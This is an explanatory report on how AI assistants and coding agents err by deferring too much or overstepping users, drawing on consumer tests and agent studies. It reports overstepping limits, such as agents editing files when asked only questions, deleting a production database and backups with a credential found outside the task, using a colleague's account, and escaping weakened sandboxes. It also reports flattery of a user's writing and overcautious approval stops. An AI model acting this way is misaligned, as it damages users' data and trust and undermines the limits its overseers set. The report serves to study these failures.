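The British consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools in September 2025 for *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. One question asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free account for savings or investments, and the annual limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice the error and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules.

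Every user who asks that question needs the correction, but whether to put the £20,000 into shares or cash depends on the user's circumstances. A 30% fall in the market would cost a shareholder £6,000 on paper, which might ruin a house purchase planned for next spring but hardly matter to someone saving for retirement in 25 years. The assistant can state the possible loss and ask when the user will need the money. If they understand the loss, can afford it and still want shares, the assistant should help them buy shares.

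A stated preference can also rest on a factual mistake, as when the restaurant investor accepts the risk without knowing about the clause on the restaurant's debts.

Which? did not test whether the tools that missed the ISA error were deferring to the user or did not know the limit. The test also can't show whether the tools were too cautious, because its experts gave credit for clear warnings, including advice to consult a professional, but did not measure needless ones.

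On legal questions, a confident instruction can do as much damage as saying nothing. Which? asked Gemini about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit, and Gemini advised withholding money. Which? warns that this can lead to deadlock or even put the customer in breach of contract. Since the user had asked for advice, this was a bad answer rather than over-assertion. A better reply would have explained that the contract may not allow withholding money and asked what it says about payment.

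Referring someone to a lawyer or financial adviser makes sense when they could lose a home or a legal right by taking a wrong step. But Anthropic found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. They need substantive help along with the referral, as does the tenant with the Monday hearing.

### Requested critique and unrequested changes in creative work

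A writer can usually ignore bad advice about a poem, and what the poem says is almost entirely their decision. An assistant can identify a repeated scene or a change in tense, but it knows much less about what effect the writer wants and cannot reliably predict whether readers will love the result.

If a novelist asks an assistant to fix the punctuation in a chapter narrated by an unrepentant thief, the assistant should fix only the punctuation. Adding a moment of remorse would change the character, and adding a note about the harm of theft would be moralizing. If the novelist asks it to cut the chapter by a third, the assistant has to choose what to remove, but it should not use the cuts to make the thief more likable.

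Unannounced changes are the worst form of this error, because the novelist might not notice one softened sentence among 4,000 words. The assistant can solve most of this problem by listing its substantive changes. If it spots something outside the request, such as a telephone in a story set in 1820, it can mention the telephone and leave it in the text.

When the novelist asks for critique, the assistant should give its own judgment instead of deferring. If they ask whether the chapter is ready to send to literary agents and the opening is dull, the assistant should say where it loses interest and why, rather than praise it. A novelist who asks how readers might react to the narrator, a thief, has also invited moral comment, so the assistant can say that some readers will find the narrator repellent, though the novelist may have intended this.

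Evidence from real users is especially scarce here. Anthropic describes one user who wanted Claude to validate their writing and then estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied with excessive flattery. Claude Mythos Preview declined to estimate the user's intelligence because it had too little information. It was right to decline, since a writing sample isn't enough for such an estimate, though an assistant can still give an opinion of the writing.

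The stakes are higher when a writer prints or shares their work. Paying to print 1,000 copies is hard to undo, and a memoir can harm a real person it names. Either would justify the assistant raising one specific concern without being asked.

### Default responses by domain and stakes

The defaults below are judgments, because almost no study outside health measures both over-deference and over-assertion in the same conversations. The defaults assume an adult user and an assistant that can only reply.

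| Domain and stakes | Default response | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Health: minor symptom | Answer the question and name the signs that would call for a doctor | A warning sign, or a condition that makes the symptom more dangerous, justifies urging prompt care |
| Health: possible emergency | Urge emergency care at once and say why | A reliable test result or new symptom can change the advice, but the user's annoyance cannot |
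| Mental health: ordinary distress | Respond to the problem without a diagnosis or a stock helpline message | A hint of self-harm or lost contact with reality calls for a direct question |
| Mental health: implausible fear or belief | Acknowledge the feeling and decline to confirm the belief | Independent evidence could support the belief, while signs of danger call for outside help |
| Mental health: suicidal thoughts | Ask about safety, name specific help and ask what makes it hard to use | Intent or a plan calls for emergency help and more persistence |
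| Relationships: everyday conflict | Help with the request and avoid a verdict on either person | A request for a frank opinion justifies one, with its limits stated |
| Relationships: threats or violence | Offer safety information without waiting for proof | Immediate danger calls for emergency services |
| Money: affordable loss | Correct factual errors and accept the user's taste for risk | Needing the money soon makes the loss worth mentioning |
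| Money: large or lasting loss | State the specific risk once, then help | Evidence that the user has considered it makes the warning unnecessary, while using someone else's money without permission may justify refusing |
| Law: routine question | Explain the rule and where it applies | An unclear location or contract term calls for a question |
| Law: home, liberty or a deadline at risk | Put the deadline first, help with the task and suggest affordable legal advice | If no adviser is available in time, give fuller help and mark what is uncertain |
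| Creative work: private draft | Make only the requested changes | A request for critique calls for a frank one |
| Creative work: submission or publication | Do the task and mention any serious problem that would be hard to fix later | A likely harm to a real person justifies a firmer warning |

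## Agents that follow bad instructions or exceed good ones

An assistant that can only reply leaves the user to act on its advice, but an agent can run commands, edit files or send messages itself. If a user gives it a poor plan, it may carry the plan out before the user sees any effect. If it disagrees with a plan, it can argue, but it can also change the plan or something related to it. Nearly all the evidence comes from programming, where tests can show whether the result works.

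### Three errors in software work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to build a login page that stores passwords as plain text. The agent is over-deferring if it builds the page without mentioning that anyone who copies the database can read every password. It is over-asserting if it stops for approval before creating each file, or if it also rewrites the payment page, which the developer didn't ask it to change.

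Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. In 38% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 10% it had gone beyond the request, for example by treating a question as permission to edit. Some of the broken instructions were requests to stop asking for confirmation. In about 90% of the episodes the only harm was extra effort and lost trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

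Those counts include only errors that developers noticed and mentioned, so they are very weak evidence of how often agents implement a flawed design without pointing out the flaw.

### Mistaken instructions

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models responded to deliberately wrong advice. Each model tried to repair 538 short programs with the help of a reviewer's note, which either identified the real bug or confidently blamed an unrelated part of the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 485 programs with the correct notes and 323 with the wrong ones. The wrong notes affected GPT-5.3 Codex least, reducing its repairs from 518 to 459. Yet when the researchers separately asked the models whether the wrong notes had identified the real bug, the models overwhelmingly said no.

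Part of the gap comes from the correct notes, which made the bugs easier to find. But the three open models did worse with a wrong note than with no note. The experiment scored only the code the models returned, and most of them ran without extended reasoning, so they had no real opportunity to object. In a conversation, some might have said that the bug was elsewhere.

An agent also can't carry out an instruction to fix a bug that doesn't exist. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but the five models changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. They often didn't try to reproduce the bug, and sometimes edited the code even after finding that it worked.

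The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. They also tested 150 cases in which an earlier repair had failed, so the code did need changing.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 edited working code | GPT-5.4 mini edited working code | Sonnet 4.6 left broken code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left broken code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 43.5% | 63.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
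| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the agents that they were allowed to make no changes prevented many needless edits, but it also led them to leave more broken code unfixed. In signal detection terms, the instruction mostly shifted the criterion, making the agents less likely to edit whether or not the code was broken. Given only the bug report, both models were less likely to edit broken code than working code. The broken cases were harder bugs, which may explain some of this, but the agents were poor at telling the two apart. More thinking time made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

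Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that models learn this habit in training, where almost every task requires a change.

### Missing requirements and useful questions

More often, an instruction is incomplete. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from programming tasks and let models ask a user for them. Models performed up to 74% better when they could interact with the user than when they couldn't. But they had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so an agent that asks whenever it is unsure may ask about the wrong tasks.

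*Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that the answer to a good question must affect whether the task succeeds, and the user must be able to give it. Someone who reports that an app crashes can say which button they pressed but probably not which function failed, so an agent that asks them about the function will lose time and still have to find out for itself.

Asking questions solves only part of the problem, because an agent that forgets the answers takes up the developer's time and still delivers the wrong program. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) used a simulated developer who revealed the requirements gradually and criticized the work along the way. The strongest models completed roughly half as many tasks as when they had all the requirements at the start. Missing information was rarely the only cause of failure. The models also introduced bugs, forgot earlier requirements and broke working code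 as the feedback accumulated.

### Suggestions and interruptions

In *Need Help?* (2024), people programmed with an ordinary chat assistant and with versions that made suggestions unasked. All of the versions that made unasked suggestions tended to raise the number of tests that people's programs passed. Despite this benefit, people generally didn't prefer the version that waited the shortest time before suggesting something, which made far more suggestions and seemed to distract them.

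*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 developers through five days of their own work. They rated the proactive AI feature easy to use, but only four (27%) found its suggestions reliable and seven (47%) felt comfortable accepting them. The developers differed widely in how much initiative they wanted it to take, so one fixed level will annoy some and underserve others.

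Developers could ignore these assistants' offers of help. An agent that stops for approval is harder to ignore because the work stops too. Frequent stops also make each one less useful. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. An agent can reduce both problems by collecting its minor questions, proceeding on stated assumptions and stopping only for decisions it can't reverse.

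### Changes beyond the request

Agents sometimes edit files when the user has only asked a question. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real programming sessions, cut each off partway and had another model continue as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the simulated user asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change.

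The counts include edits to comments and documentation. A human checker who ignored such edits would have counted roughly half as many, judging from a sample of ten. Severe overreach was also uncommon. Across this and two other scenarios, the models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a 10-point scale where 1 is the least concerning.

Overreach can do more damage when the request is vague. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks with something nearby that the agent should leave alone. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some junk files and the only copy of the company's production passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have passed it.

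How often agents overstepped depended heavily on the product around the model. In three products that let the agent continue by default, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, while in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. On matched tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when it wasn't told what it was allowed to touch, and in none when it was.

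Written limits seem to work less well when they are part of a project's standing instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 such instructions with the code that agents later produced and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents followed some rules every time and others never. Compliance varied with the type of rule, so limits on scope may do better or worse than the average. When Lim and Neo added a rule against changing read-only files, two of their three models stopped entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, still changed them in 13 of 100 sessions.

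Somebody has to check every extra edit an agent makes, even a small one that improves the code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) cites research linking larger changes to more defects and slower reviews, and notes that a model's rewrite can pass the existing tests and still change what a program does. The agent may not have checked its own work either. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found agents deleting the wrong file because they had not looked at which other files depended on it.

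### A production database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them.

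The agent needed a credential to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. In a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, a site that collects software mishaps, Crane explains that PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The site criticizes Railway for issuing such powerful credentials and PocketOS for storing one with its code.

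Railway (2026) confirms that an agent deleted a production database using a credential it had found on a developer's machine, and that deletions made this way took effect immediately. Someone who deleted the same data from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the route the agent used. It also recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

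The agent's reasons are much less certain. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes what led to the deletion.

Better judgment by the agent would have prevented the loss, but two safeguards would have helped even if the agent was wrong. A credential limited to web addresses would also have prevented the loss, and a 48-hour delay would have made the deletion far less damaging, though it would not have stopped it.

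### Going beyond granted access

Developers have begun to measure how often their agents exceed the access they were given. According to Lim and Neo, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond a user's authorization to keep a task running. Anthropic's report covering its Mythos 5.1 model found actions with checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single stretches of model output). These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own.

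Even at that rate, the risk adds up, because an agent may need hundreds of completions for one task. If a task took 200 completions and the risk were the same each time, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 2% of tasks.

Rates are far higher in tests that tempt agents to exceed their limits. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated work environments) in a fifth to a third of scenarios, and that simple measures such as stating the sandbox's rules cut this by up to 96%. Anthropic also reported fewer sandbox escapes with Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The scenarios placed something useful just out of bounds, so the results show what agents may do in that situation, but not how often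 it arises in ordinary work.

### Deleting a column that another service reads

A developer asks an agent to delete the "region" column from a customer database because the company's website no longer uses it. The agent searches the code and finds that the billing service still reads the column to calculate tax, so invoices will fail if the column is deleted. The developer may have overlooked this, or may know that billing is about to switch to another column.

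Let p be the chance that the deletion is a mistake, D the damage if it is, and W the cost of waiting for an answer. The agent should hold off and ask when

pD > W

Suppose p is 0.5 and the developer is responsible for both services. Failed invoices cost $100 an hour. With a backup, somebody can restore the column an hour after noticing the problem. Without one, reconstructing the data costs a further $10,000. A developer at their desk notices the problem within an hour and can answer a question for about $5 of their time. A developer who has left for the night won't notice the problem or answer a question for ten hours.

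| Situation | Expected damage from deleting now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, developer present | $100 | $5 | Ask |
| No backup, developer present | $5,100 | $5 | Ask |
| Backup, developer away, nothing urgent | $550 | $50 | Leave the deletion until morning |
| Backup, developer away, a $2,000 release held up | $550 | $2,000 | Delete the column and report it |
| No backup, developer away, a $2,000 release held up | $5,550 | $2,000 | Leave the deletion until morning |

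With the developer away, waiting for a reply would delay the work longer, which favors going ahead, but nobody will notice the failed invoices until morning. Whether the agent should proceed overnight then depends mostly on whether someone can undo the deletion.

The agent can often improve its options before choosing. It can make a backup and check that it works, or write the deletion script, test it on a copy and leave it ready to run. It can also finish the rest of the work in the meantime, so that waiting causes less delay. Ideally, it would search for other uses of the column before the developer goes home.

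Suppose the developer replies, "I know about billing. Delete it." The agent should then delete the column, much as Anthropic wants Claude to fix a bug the user's way after voicing a concern. But if the column belongs to a billing team that has not agreed, the agent should decline, even if the expected benefits of deletion outweigh the expected harms, because the developer can't accept that loss on the team's behalf. The agent can still draft a message to the team for the developer to send.

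### Confidence to object and confidence to act

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that billing should work out the region from each customer's postal address. That is plenty of confidence for telling the developer, but far too little for rewriting the billing service unasked.

Horvitz's threshold, C / (B + C), shows why. If a suggestion is worth $200 when right (B) and wastes $5 when wrong (C), the agent should make it whenever it is more than about 2.4% sure. Making an unrequested rewrite instead of suggesting it adds little benefit, because it saves only the minute the developer would need to approve the idea, worth perhaps $5. If a wrong rewrite charged customers the wrong tax and cost $1,000 to fix, the agent would have to be about 99.5% sure before acting. When the developer is away, approval takes longer and the threshold falls, but the agent can usually avoid the problem by leaving the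 column where it is.

Acting also requires the agent to be right about more things than objecting does. To object, it needs to be right that billing reads the column, but to rewrite billing safely, it must also be right that postal addresses give the same regions, that no other program relies on the old method and that the developer wants the change now. If it is 90% sure of each of the four points and they are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all of them are true.

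A mistaken rewrite goes straight to customers, whereas the developer sees a mistaken objection first and may know why it is wrong. The developer may not think to look for a rewrite after asking only for a column to be deleted.

An agent can be certain about an action and still lack permission to take it. In one of Lim and Neo's simulated sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted a user's work through a colleague's account. The user objected that this credited the work to the colleague and would notify her team, and asked the agent either to withdraw the submission or to let the user handle it. The agent used the colleague's account again to withdraw it.
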